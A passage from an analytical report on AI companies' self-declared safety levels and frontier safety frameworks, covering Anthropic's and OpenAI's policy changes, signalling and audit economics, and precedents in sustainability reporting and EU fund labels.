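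Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they also saw value in the promise, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted intense scrutiny. They doubted that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risks would have the same effect. They suggested that Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, or to board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

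The change made the policy both more candid and weaker. If Anthropic was never going to pause while its rivals continued, the old wording falsely reassured the public, and the new wording is more accurate. But outsiders also lost an easy way to recognise a broken promise. Releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards would have breached version 2.2 unless Anthropic invoked its exception. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could release the same model without breaking a promise, provided that it published its reasons and none of the promises that depend on rivals applied.

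Anthropic has since slowed down without a prior commitment to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that a company can push its rivals towards better practices by adopting them first.

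This is some evidence against the view that Anthropic will only slow down if a policy forces it to. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do next time, since a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it becomes too expensive.

#### Changing the rules alone

Version 3 was an unusually large revision, but Anthropic had changed its rules before, sometimes soon after finding them difficult to meet. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said the shorter limit led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level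 of capability.

Both explanations are plausible, and not every change has weakened the policy. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted part of a Risk Report, but it also lets the company show the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance. The policy's changelog lists these changes.

### How a declared risk level decides which promises apply

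The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for "Critical" models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time OpenAI had given a model that level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

In OpenAI's scheme, "Critical" means that a model needs stronger safeguards, not that it is too dangerous to release, so Astra's quick release was consistent with its risk level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The risk level therefore visibly affected what ordinary customers could buy. But OpenAI itself decided both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient.

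A Claude model with the same hacking ability would not receive an equivalent level under Anthropic's policy, which has no cybersecurity threshold. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic could restrict such a model for other reasons, but a customer who saw "Critical" on one product and no cyber level on the other might wrongly conclude that the second was safer.

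#### Weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns the development of novel weapons. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Because the model reached CB-1, Anthropic has to maintain its ASL-3 protections. If the model had also reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend those protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers.

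Anthropic also changed what CB-2 means. Under the February 2026 definition, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A finding in September that a model was not CB-2 therefore did not mean quite the same as it would have in March.

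#### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to judge, and more depends on it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, the threshold at the time. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The new version also dropped the requirement to make a detailed case that a model's risks were under control if it crossed the old threshold. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross that threshold.

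The new threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with AI's own contributions as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. A company would therefore need an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one. Since July 2026, the threshold has also excluded a case in which AI tools speed up research enormously but other factors slow it down by a similar amount. Anthropic excludes this case because the existing trend might then continue, and it wants to detect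 the start of rapid self-improvement.

Events in November 2026 showed how much room this leaves for judgement:

- **2 November.** In a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. It added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing that relayed TechCrunch's report.
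- **5 November.** The non-profit METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- **9 November.** Anthropic's documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
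- **10 November.** In another filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic's research is heading. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic must get an external review now or can wait for a more capable model. The policy requires external review of reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic's position was that its newest released model had not met that standard. The policy also lists external review among Anthropic's plans once it reaches the threshold.

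Other safeguards were not yet complete when Anthropic declared the threshold met, before 2027. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) had called it plausible that its systems would reach this stage as early as 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. When it made the declaration, it had marked the moonshot projects and the search for flaws in its filters as complete, but comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development was not due until 1 January 2027.

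The declaration supports one of Anthropic's arguments for version 3. The company had said it would be easier to admit crossing a threshold if doing so did not trigger a pause, and it made the admission before it thought any current model had crossed. However, METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a filing. Either could have encouraged Anthropic to be open, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the admission.

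METR's review also gave outsiders a second opinion from people who had seen the internal evidence, which Anthropic's own reports could not provide. Readers still could not examine much of that evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's wider report on its research, and that this made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. He argued that a full account of what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster too.

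### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI evaluated the frameworks of twelve companies. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can be catastrophic. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility for them within the company.

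The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 52%. To see how this can exceed every company's own score, suppose there are only two criteria. Company A scores 80% on identifying risks and 0% on reducing them, while Company B scores 0% on identifying risks and 60% on reducing them. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the stronger part of each framework would average 70%.

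The figure of 52% therefore means that most companies could improve their frameworks greatly by copying better approaches that rivals have already written down. They would still fall well short of full marks, because on many criteria even the best framework is weak. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way of looking for risks nobody had yet thought of.

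These scores measure companies' written policies, whereas the study of the White House commitments looked for public evidence of what companies had done. A company might ignore a thorough framework or take excellent precautions under a vague one, so a score of 35% does not show how safe a company is or what share of its promises it kept. The scores also depend on which 65 criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so a small difference between two companies may mean little.

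A written policy is still worth scoring, because nobody can hold a company to a safeguard it never specified. But scoring also gives companies an incentive to improve the wording first. A company could raise its score by copying a rival's paragraph on when to pause, even if it had no plan for carrying out a pause.

The December 2025 assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which might gain marks for its Risk Reports and lose some for removing the promise to pause. The earlier score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how the current policy would do.

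## What a declared level tells an outsider

A company knows far more about its own safety practices than its customers or legislators do. When it declares a level, these outsiders have to decide how much to change their opinion of the company. That depends mainly on how often companies that do not deserve the level would claim it anyway. Economists have studied the same problem in job applications, product warranties and the labels on boxes of fruit.

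### How much a declaration changes the odds

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI developers are strict, meaning they would delay a model that missed the security standard in the invented Level 3, and the other 700 are lax. Outsiders know these proportions but not which developers are strict. Of the strict developers, 95% (285) declare Level 3.

If 80% of the lax developers also declare Level 3, they add 560 to the 285 strict developers who declare it, for a total of 845. The probability that a developer declaring Level 3 is strict is then 285/845, or 34%. An outsider would have estimated 30% without the declaration, so they learn very little from it. If only 10% of the lax developers declare Level 3, the probability is 285/355, or 80%.

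| Share of lax developers that declare Level 3 | Chance that a declarer is strict | Chance that a silent developer is strict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% |

When 80% of lax developers declare Level 3, an outsider learns more from silence than from a declaration. Silence lowers the estimated chance that a developer is strict by 20 percentage points, while a declaration raises it by only four.

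How much a declaration tells an outsider depends on the ratio between the rates at which strict and lax developers declare, here 95 to 80 or 95 to 10. Persuading the last few strict developers to declare barely changes this ratio. If all strict developers and 80% of lax ones declared, still only 35% of those declaring would be strict.

The starting proportion of strict developers also matters. If only 100 of the 1,000 developers were strict, about half of those making the declaration would be strict, even if 90% of the lax developers stayed silent. Nobody knows the true proportion among AI developers, so an outsider cannot calculate how likely a real company is to be strict. But they can ask what would stop a lax company from making the same claim.

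### Claims that cost lax companies more

A declared level may tell an outsider little if it is equally easy for every signatory to declare. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that when employers can observe applicants' education but not how productive they will be, education separates good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to get, counting money, time and effort. Otherwise, all applicants face the same choice and make it the same way.

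In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, and each unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker earns 1 without education, or 2 − *y* after paying for it. It is not worth getting if *y* is more than 1.
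- A more productive worker earns 1 without it, or 2 − *y*/2 with it. It is worth getting if *y* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. With a lower requirement everybody would get the education, and with a higher one nobody would. Raising the requirement between those limits, say from 1.1 to 1.9, costs each productive worker another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. That waste is less of a concern in AI safety, because better protection for model weights is useful even if nobody treats it as a signal.

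Level 3 could work in this way, since its promise to delay a release burdens a lax company more than a careful one. But if the lax company can judge itself compliant and release the model on time, declaring Level 3 burdens both about equally and requires little more than a press release. In Spence's model, employers can see an applicant's education, whereas an outsider reading a self-assessed level has only the company's word that it meets that level.

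### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing in itself. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, the employer can find out by asking her, because she has no reason to lie. If she wants the better-paid, more demanding job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

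A lax developer that wants customers to think it is strict resembles the second Sally. The resemblance is imperfect because a government customer might believe a very high claim and insist on security that the company cannot provide. Such a company may therefore want to look somewhat better than it is, but not perfect.

Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed this intermediate case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the better-informed party reveals only a broad range containing the truth, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives a simple version that can be applied to safety claims.

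Suppose that companies' security is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each company wants outsiders to think it is 0.1 better than it is. Exact claims would not stay credible, because outsiders would subtract 0.1 from every claim, companies would add another 0.1, and so on. But two broad claims can stay credible, with "low" meaning below 0.3 and "high" meaning anything above. Outsiders assume that a "low" company averages 0.15 and a "high" one averages 0.65. A company at 0.2 would like them to think it is at 0.3. It truthfully says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so saying "high" would exaggerate its security by too much.

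The "high" claim in this example covers 70% of companies, many of them mediocre. Adding more levels would not help. Wolitzky's equations imply that three claims can stay distinct only if companies want to exaggerate by less than a twelfth of the scale. If they want to exaggerate by a quarter of the scale or more, not even two can. A three-level scale with no checks could therefore convey only two levels' worth of information, or none.

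An unverified claim is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. Wolitzky observes that if everyone knows a speaker wants to look better than it is, the speaker can credibly admit to being at the bottom. A company that declares Level 1 when it could have claimed Level 3 just as easily is probably telling the truth.

A developer's comparison of its own practices can also be credible. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products, and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer would ignore a claim that both are excellent. But the seller doesn't mind which one it sells, so it can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a developer might be believed when it says that its testing is stronger than its security. A menu of commitments such as the EU's AI Pact is poor at ranking companies against each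 other, but it might still show where each company thinks its strengths lie. Wolitzky warns that this result may be fragile, and a developer whose customers cared more about security than testing would again have a reason to lie.

These models assume that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin note that real people lie less than game theory suggests. Some lax companies may also decline to claim Level 3 because their managers would be uncomfortable making a false claim, which would make an actual Level 3 declaration more informative than the models predict.

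### When silence is bad news

A different argument suggests that companies would reveal their quality without a law requiring it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds, and the buyer can count them after the sale. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie.

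A seller with 100 apples will label the box, because that earns the highest price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label the box too. The same reasoning applies to each smaller number, until buyers assume that a box labelled "at least six apples" holds exactly six and that an unlabelled box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly concludes that buyers assume whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

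If a trustworthy auditor could cheaply determine each developer's level, AI companies might behave like the apple sellers. Those at Level 3 would publish the auditor's finding, those at Level 2 would publish theirs to avoid being mistaken for Level 1, and customers would assume that companies that published nothing were at the lowest level.

The argument fails if nobody can count the apples. A seller with six can then write "100" on the box. Buyers learn to ignore the labels, so a seller who really has 100 cannot get a better price by saying so. Buyers also can't infer that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with no apples would have written "100" too. Grossman recognised that some claims are hard to verify, and gave the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". An AI company's claim that "we have robust controls" is also hard to verify.

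A self-assessed Level 3 is a specific claim, but outsiders cannot check it directly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theories assume either that people can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything without any downside. Declared levels usually fall between these two assumptions, because a company can lie about its level but runs some risk of getting caught.

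#### Promising to pay if things go wrong

Grossman also considered the case where buyers cannot verify quality. Sellers can then offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. In his model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality.

A developer might promise to pay its customers a total of $100 million if somebody steals its model weights within a year. On average, the promise costs $1 million for a company with a 1% chance of a theft and $10 million for a company with a 10% chance. It is therefore cheaper for the safer company, as Spence's theory requires, and no one has to inspect either company's data centre in advance.

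A warranty against theft works only if outsiders learn of the theft, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about one. Warranties also work badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. They could therefore support claims about ordinary security failures better than claims about the gravest risks.

### How much checking it takes to deter a false claim

Suppose an outside body audits a random share *a* of the companies that declare Level 3. If an audited company's claim is false, the auditors discover this with probability *d*, in which case the company pays a penalty *F*. The false claim brings the company a gain *g*, perhaps from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

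The company pays the penalty only if it is both audited and found out, so its expected penalty is *a* × *d* × *F*. If it cares only about its average profit, lying does not pay when:

*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*

With a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $40 million, *a* × *d* has to be at least 10/40, or 25%. If audits always detect a false claim, the outside body has to audit 25% of declarers. If audits detect false claims half the time, it has to audit 50%. If they detect them less than a quarter of the time, even auditing every declarer would not be enough.

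This calculation assumes that a company keeps its gain after it is caught. If exposure also cancels the gain, perhaps because customers leave at once, a company that lies receives *g* only when it escapes detection. The condition becomes *a* × *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*), where the right side is 10/50, or 20%. The necessary audit rate falls to 20% if audits always detect a lie and to 40% if they detect it half the time.

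In the earlier example of two rival developers, a company lost $200 million of business by delaying its model when its rival did not. If falsely claiming to have met the security standard saves a company that much, a $40 million penalty cannot deter it, however often companies are audited. The penalty would have to be at least $200 million even if every company were audited and every false claim caught.

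This condition also explains how a scheme could move from the second row of the earlier table to the third. Suppose that, of the 700 lax developers, 140 see no benefit in declaring Level 3, 490 would gain up to $10 million from it, and 70 would gain more. Without audits, 560 of them declare Level 3, and only 34% of all declarers are strict. Audits that bring the expected penalty to $10 million deter the 490. The other 70 still lie, but 80% of declarers are now strict.

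Audits can also wrongly fail strict companies. If this happens in 5% of their audits and the scheme audits half of all declarers, each strict company that declares faces an expected penalty of 50% × 5% × $40 million, or $1 million. A strict company that gains little from declaring might then decide not to.

The penalty can be lost sales instead of a fine. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality because they expect profitable future sales. If customers' trust is worth $5 million a year to a developer and a scandal would destroy it for eight years, the developer stands to lose the same $40 million, ignoring interest. AI developers release new models often, so they have more reputation to protect than Spence's job applicants, who enter the market only occasionally.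 But customers can't punish a false claim they never discover, so the condition must still account for the chance of detection.

### How many levels a scheme should have

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that more levels can give the public less information when companies choose whether to apply for a certificate. If a certifier publishes exact scores, companies of middling quality may not apply. Broader grades encourage them to apply, and the information gained from their participation can outweigh the detail lost. In some circumstances, a pass or fail grade is best.

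For example, suppose companies' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company will pay for certification only if it raises its reputation by at least 18 points. If certification reveals exact scores, companies below 36 stay out. Outsiders assume those companies average 18, so a company that scores 25 would gain only 7 points by revealing its score.

Now suppose the certifier gives every company scoring from 20 to 40 a single "bronze" grade and still publishes exact scores above that. Outsiders assume that bronze companies average 30 and uncertified ones average 10. The company scoring 25 applies, because certification raises outsiders' estimate of its score by 20 points. Outsiders can now tell a 25 from a 5, though they can no longer tell a 37 from a 39.

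A low entry grade brings in more companies but does less to encourage them to improve afterwards. If bronze were the only grade, a company scoring 45 would gain nothing in reputation by reaching 80. A second grade at 50 would give it a reason to improve, but would also show that every company still on bronze had scored below 50, and some of them might prefer to leave the scheme.

An easy first level can also put off the best companies. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, found that when outsiders have some information of their own, the companies that barely qualify gain the most from boasting. Boasting can then make a company look weak, so good companies may stay silent. A leading laboratory might be embarrassed to announce that it tests its models before release, as the invented Level 1 requires. Harbaugh and To found that standards solve this problem if they are difficult enough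 or finely graded enough, which supports adding a demanding level above an easy first one.

The number of levels in a scale can depend on who sponsors it. *Green, greener, greenest* (Li and van 't Veld, 2015) compares environmental labels sponsored by industry, campaign groups and governments, and finds that the three have very different incentives to offer grades such as silver, gold and platinum. In its model, industry sponsors are indifferent between offering one standard and offering several. AI companies that write their own scale may likewise have chosen the number of levels for reasons other than informing their customers.

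Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that a certifier has measured each company and decides how much detail to publish. In a self-assessed scheme, nobody else has measured the companies, so extra levels give them more to claim without giving outsiders more evidence. In the cheap-talk model, too, fine distinctions stop being informative when companies want to exaggerate. A scheme without checks would do better to start with one or two levels whose requirements outsiders can verify themselves, such as publishing test results. It could add harder levels once auditors can tell them apart.

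### Voluntary schemes as clubs

A company could take every precaution in Level 3 without joining any scheme, but it might join for the reputation. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members share a good reputation. One member can use the reputation without leaving less for the others, and the club can deny it to non-members. A company that joins can therefore use the club's name to persuade the public, instead of having to do so alone.

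Lax members make the name less valuable. In the example above, when 10% of lax developers declare Level 3, a developer that declares it is 78 percentage points more likely to be strict than one that doesn't. When 80% of them declare it, the difference shrinks to 24 points. Strict members still bear the full burden of any delays but get less credit for them, so some may leave, which would make the name even less valuable.

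Prakash's *Environmental Self-Governance* lists monitoring and enforcement among the main challenges for voluntary programmes, along with persuading sponsors to set one up and giving companies enough reason to join. A self-declared level has trouble working as a club, because if any company can announce that it has reached Level 3, nobody can exclude the companies that have not.

Strict enforcement makes the reputation more valuable but may drive members away. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash examined how programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency handle this trade-off. They found that the programmes offering the greatest relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to the programmes' design, which varies with the rewards offered.

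A graded scheme can ease the conflict by admitting many companies at the bottom while reserving the top level for a few. But somebody has to be able to move a company down a level, or the top level will fill up with lax companies, as an ungraded club would.

### Why signalling and accountability are not opposites

Penalties for false claims can make a declared level a better signal. If audits never make mistakes, a strict company that declares Level 3 expects to pay nothing, while a lax one expects to pay $10 million in the example above. Declaring Level 3, which would otherwise be free, now costs the lax company more than the strict one, and Spence identified this difference as the condition for a signal to work. Critics of voluntary pledges sometimes treat signalling as a substitute for accountability, but a declaration can both improve a company's image and constrain the company.

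A declaration made for publicity can also help outsiders to hold the company to it:

- **Staff** can compare the public claim with what they see at work. If 200 employees know that the claim is false and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. The true figure could be much lower, because employees who share the same loyalties or fears may all stay silent together.
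- **Customers** can copy the requirements of Level 3 into a contract, so that the company owes them compensation if it falls short.
- **Courts** can compare a specific statement with the evidence, where the law penalises false claims to customers or investors.

All three work better with a specific claim than with a vague one. But if customers reward both equally, a company has good reason to choose the vague one, because it improves the company's image just as much and is less likely to be enforced.

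Signalling can also hinder accountability. Legislators who find a voluntary declaration reassuring may see less need for a law. If penalties apply only to companies that declare a level, a company can avoid them by declaring none. The 490 lax developers that the audits deterred only had to stop claiming Level 3, which told outsiders more about them but made their models no safer. They have a reason to improve only if they lose something by not declaring a level, such as customers who refuse to buy from a company without a verified one.

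## Self-declared grades in sustainability reporting, products and funds

Mining companies, fund managers and computer makers declared their own grades long before AI developers made safety pledges. In these schemes, someone else wrote the grades and the company chose which one to claim. Some of the schemes ran for years before their sponsors abolished the grades, so they provide evidence of how declared levels fare over time. AI pledges are too recent to provide such evidence.

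### Grades for how much a company disclosed

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit organisation, publishes guidelines that most large companies have used for their sustainability reports, which cover subjects such as pollution, injuries and corruption. Its 2006 guidelines introduced three "application levels", A, B and C, based on how many of GRI's indicators a report addressed. An A report had to address every core indicator and any extra ones for the company's industry, although a company could address an indicator by explaining why it had left the information out. A plus sign, as in A+, meant that an outside firm had verified the report.

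Each company declared its own level and could ask GRI or another outside body to confirm it. GRI, however, checked whether the required items were in the report, not whether they were accurate.

GRI intended its levels to measure openness. A mining company that reported on every indicator could declare an A even if it admitted to 40 chemical spills, while a rival with no spills that reported on only ten indicators could declare only a C. According to *GRI G4* (Mancilla, 2013), the aim was to bring companies into reporting gradually by asking beginners for only a few disclosures.

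But the letters looked like school grades, and people read them that way. Mancilla found that many companies confused their level with the quality of their report, or even with their performance. Reuters Events reported in 2013 that some companies liked the levels because readers might mistake them for a mark of good performance. GRI had insisted for years that the levels did not measure performance, but a reader who saw only "A+" would not have seen that disclaimer.

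The levels also affected what companies reported. The sustainability consultancy BSR noted that most reporting companies thought the levels encouraged box-ticking, and that some disclosed indicators that hardly mattered to their business just to reach a higher grade. These extra disclosures made reports longer but no more useful.

Some companies also claimed to have disclosed indicators that they had not properly reported. Baker, in *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn't the scandal*, relays research from Vienna University in which 86% of companies said they had disclosed the top workforce indicators, but only 11% met the indicators' full requirements. If both figures refer to the whole sample, only about one claim in eight was fully justified. Baker took the figures from a blogger's summary, so they are weaker evidence than the study itself.

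#### What the top-graded reports left out

Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, tested the top grades against outside evidence. He examined 23 reports for 2007 graded A or A+, 11 from energy companies and 12 from mining companies. His team searched newspapers, databases, government documents and campaign groups' websites for damaging events involving the same companies in that year. They counted only significant events that fell under a GRI indicator and appeared in at least two independent sources. They found 116 such events and looked for each one in the company's report.

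The reports clearly described about 10% of the events. They did not mention 54% at all, and gave an incomplete or distorted account of the other 36%. (The paper's abstract describes 90% as "not reported", which includes the events that companies mentioned poorly.)

BP's report was one of the clearer ones, disclosing a $12 million fine in Alaska. The German energy company RWE was less open. The European Commission was investigating it for abusing its market position, but RWE's report mentioned only the Commission's demand for independent operators for distribution networks. Residents near Teck Cominco's Red Dog mine in Alaska had announced they would sue over more than 770 environmental violations. The company did not explicitly address the violations in its report, and argued that the mine's recorded releases were "not pollution in the conventional sense".

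A company could also disclose a problem and still give a misleading impression. Petrobras reported that it had 86 spills in 2007, but illustrated the subject with a photograph of a clean-up exercise. Across all 23 reports, Boiral found only ten photographs that clearly showed pollution.

Outside verification did not prevent these omissions. In Boiral's list of the sample, 19 of the 23 reports carried an A+, although his discussion gives 18 of 22. He cites earlier criticism that verifiers lacked independence and that company executives controlled the process. Even an honest verifier might miss an omission, because checking every statement in a report does not reveal an event the report leaves out. Similarly, an auditor who checked only an AI developer's published test results might miss a test the developer had not published.

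Boiral's results show that an A did not guarantee a complete or balanced report, which GRI's own principles required. He examined no B, C or ungraded reports, so companies with an A may still have been more open than the rest. He also studied only two heavily criticised industries in a single year, and some of the 116 events were accusations not yet proved.

#### Why the ranking came back

In May 2013, GRI launched G4, a new version of its guidelines without the A, B and C levels. Companies could instead choose between two options, "core" and "comprehensive". Under both, a company identified the issues that mattered most to its business. For each of these issues, the core option required at least one indicator and the comprehensive option required all of them. GRI said it did not expect companies to progress from core to comprehensive, and it dropped the plus sign, according to Reuters Events.

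Accountancy Europe, which represents the accounting profession, had warned that dropping the levels might discourage smaller companies from reporting. For example, a small manufacturer that could meet the requirements for a C might not attempt a report under the new rules.

People also ranked the two new options, core and comprehensive. GRI kept both when it turned its guidelines into formal standards, but later proposed a different reporting model and published the comments it received. One commenter complained that the options had divided companies into "Class A" and "Class B". A German consultancy wanted A, B and C back because they could show a company's progress. GRI has since dropped core and comprehensive too. The designers of an AI scheme with three commitment levels should expect customers to treat the levels as safety grades, however the documentation describes them.

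### Levels for members of the UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary programme whose corporate members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Each submits an annual report called a Communication on Progress. In 2011 the Compact began sorting members by the contents of these reports, using a system it had developed partly with GRI, according to IAS Plus' *United Nations Global Compact launches 'Differentiation Programme' on sustainability performance and reporting*.

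The system had three levels, whose criteria appear in UN Global Compact's *Basic Guide* and in guidance from the Global Compact Network:

- **Learner.** The company's report lacked at least one of the required elements. The company had a single 12-month grace period in which to submit a complete one.
- **Active.** The report contained a statement of support from the chief executive, a description of practical actions, and a measurement of outcomes. A company that skipped one of the four subject areas had to explain why.
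- **Advanced.** The company declared that it also met further criteria, which concerned how it governed and managed sustainability.

Like GRI's letters, the levels described reports, although the words "Learner" and "Advanced" sound like descriptions of companies. A company could be Active while missing all its targets, as long as it measured and reported the results, and one with excellent working conditions could be a Learner because its report contained no measurements.

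A company could also use the same report to earn a grade in both schemes. The UN Global Compact published a guide to meeting the Advanced criteria and GRI's G4 guidelines at the same time. This saved companies work. But a customer who saw both grades might think two organisations had separately confirmed the company's performance, when both grades could rest on one set of claims the company had made about itself.

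The Compact has since replaced the free-form reports with a standard questionnaire and stopped assigning levels. The Compact says in *Are there any differentiation "Levels" within the CoP?* that levels might return once it better understands the data that companies submit and how to use them to show progress. The 2026 questionnaire still has no scoring or ranking.

The Compact did not mention false declarations when it explained why it ended the levels, and ending them was not an admission that members had lied. But in 2011 it decided who counted as advanced before it had collected comparable answers, and the reverse order would have been better. Several AI pledges are now in a similar position, because companies describe their precautions so differently that a grader would struggle to compare them.

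The Compact penalises members that submit nothing. Under its later reporting policy, a company that misses the 31 July deadline becomes "non-communicating". If it still has not submitted by 31 December, the Compact expels it the next day and publishes its name. A company that submits an unimpressive questionnaire on time stays in good standing. The rule makes members report, but it does not show whether membership makes them behave better.

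### Investment funds that classified themselves

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has applied since March 2021, is a law and not a voluntary pledge. But it left fund managers to decide which of its articles described each of their funds:

- **Article 9** covers funds whose objective is sustainable investment.
- **Article 8** covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics.
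- **Article 6** is the usual name for the category containing all other funds.

The articles determined what a manager had to disclose about a fund. Investors and managers soon called Article 9 funds "dark green" and Article 8 funds "light green", although the articles were not meant as grades. National Law Review's *Council Position on SFDR Reform Agreed* (2026) describes a widely shared concern that the rules had become a "quasi-labelling regime".

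Fund managers had a commercial reason to claim the highest category, Article 9. In *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds*, a report for the investment research company Morningstar, Bioy, Wang and Carabia (2023) found that Article 9 funds attracted new money throughout 2022, while Article 8 and Article 6 funds grew much more slowly or lost money for most of the year. The category may not have caused the difference, since the funds also held different investments, but a manager would have had little reason to give up Article 9 status.

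#### The wave of downgrades

Article 9 status then became harder to claim. EU authorities clarified that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from assets such as cash and hedges, and from January 2023 detailed new rules required managers to publish more about each fund's sustainability.

Many managers reclassified funds before the new disclosures were due, moving 307 from Article 9 to Article 8 between September 2022 and mid-January 2023. These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of all the money in Article 9.

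| Article 9 funds | End of September 2022 | Mid-January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of funds | 1,080 | 891 |
| Share of EU fund assets | 5.2% | 3.3% |

The number of funds fell by only 189 because new and upgraded funds partly replaced the 307 that left. Those 307 made up about 28% of the original funds but held 40% of the money. Many of the large ones were index funds that tracked the EU's own climate benchmarks.

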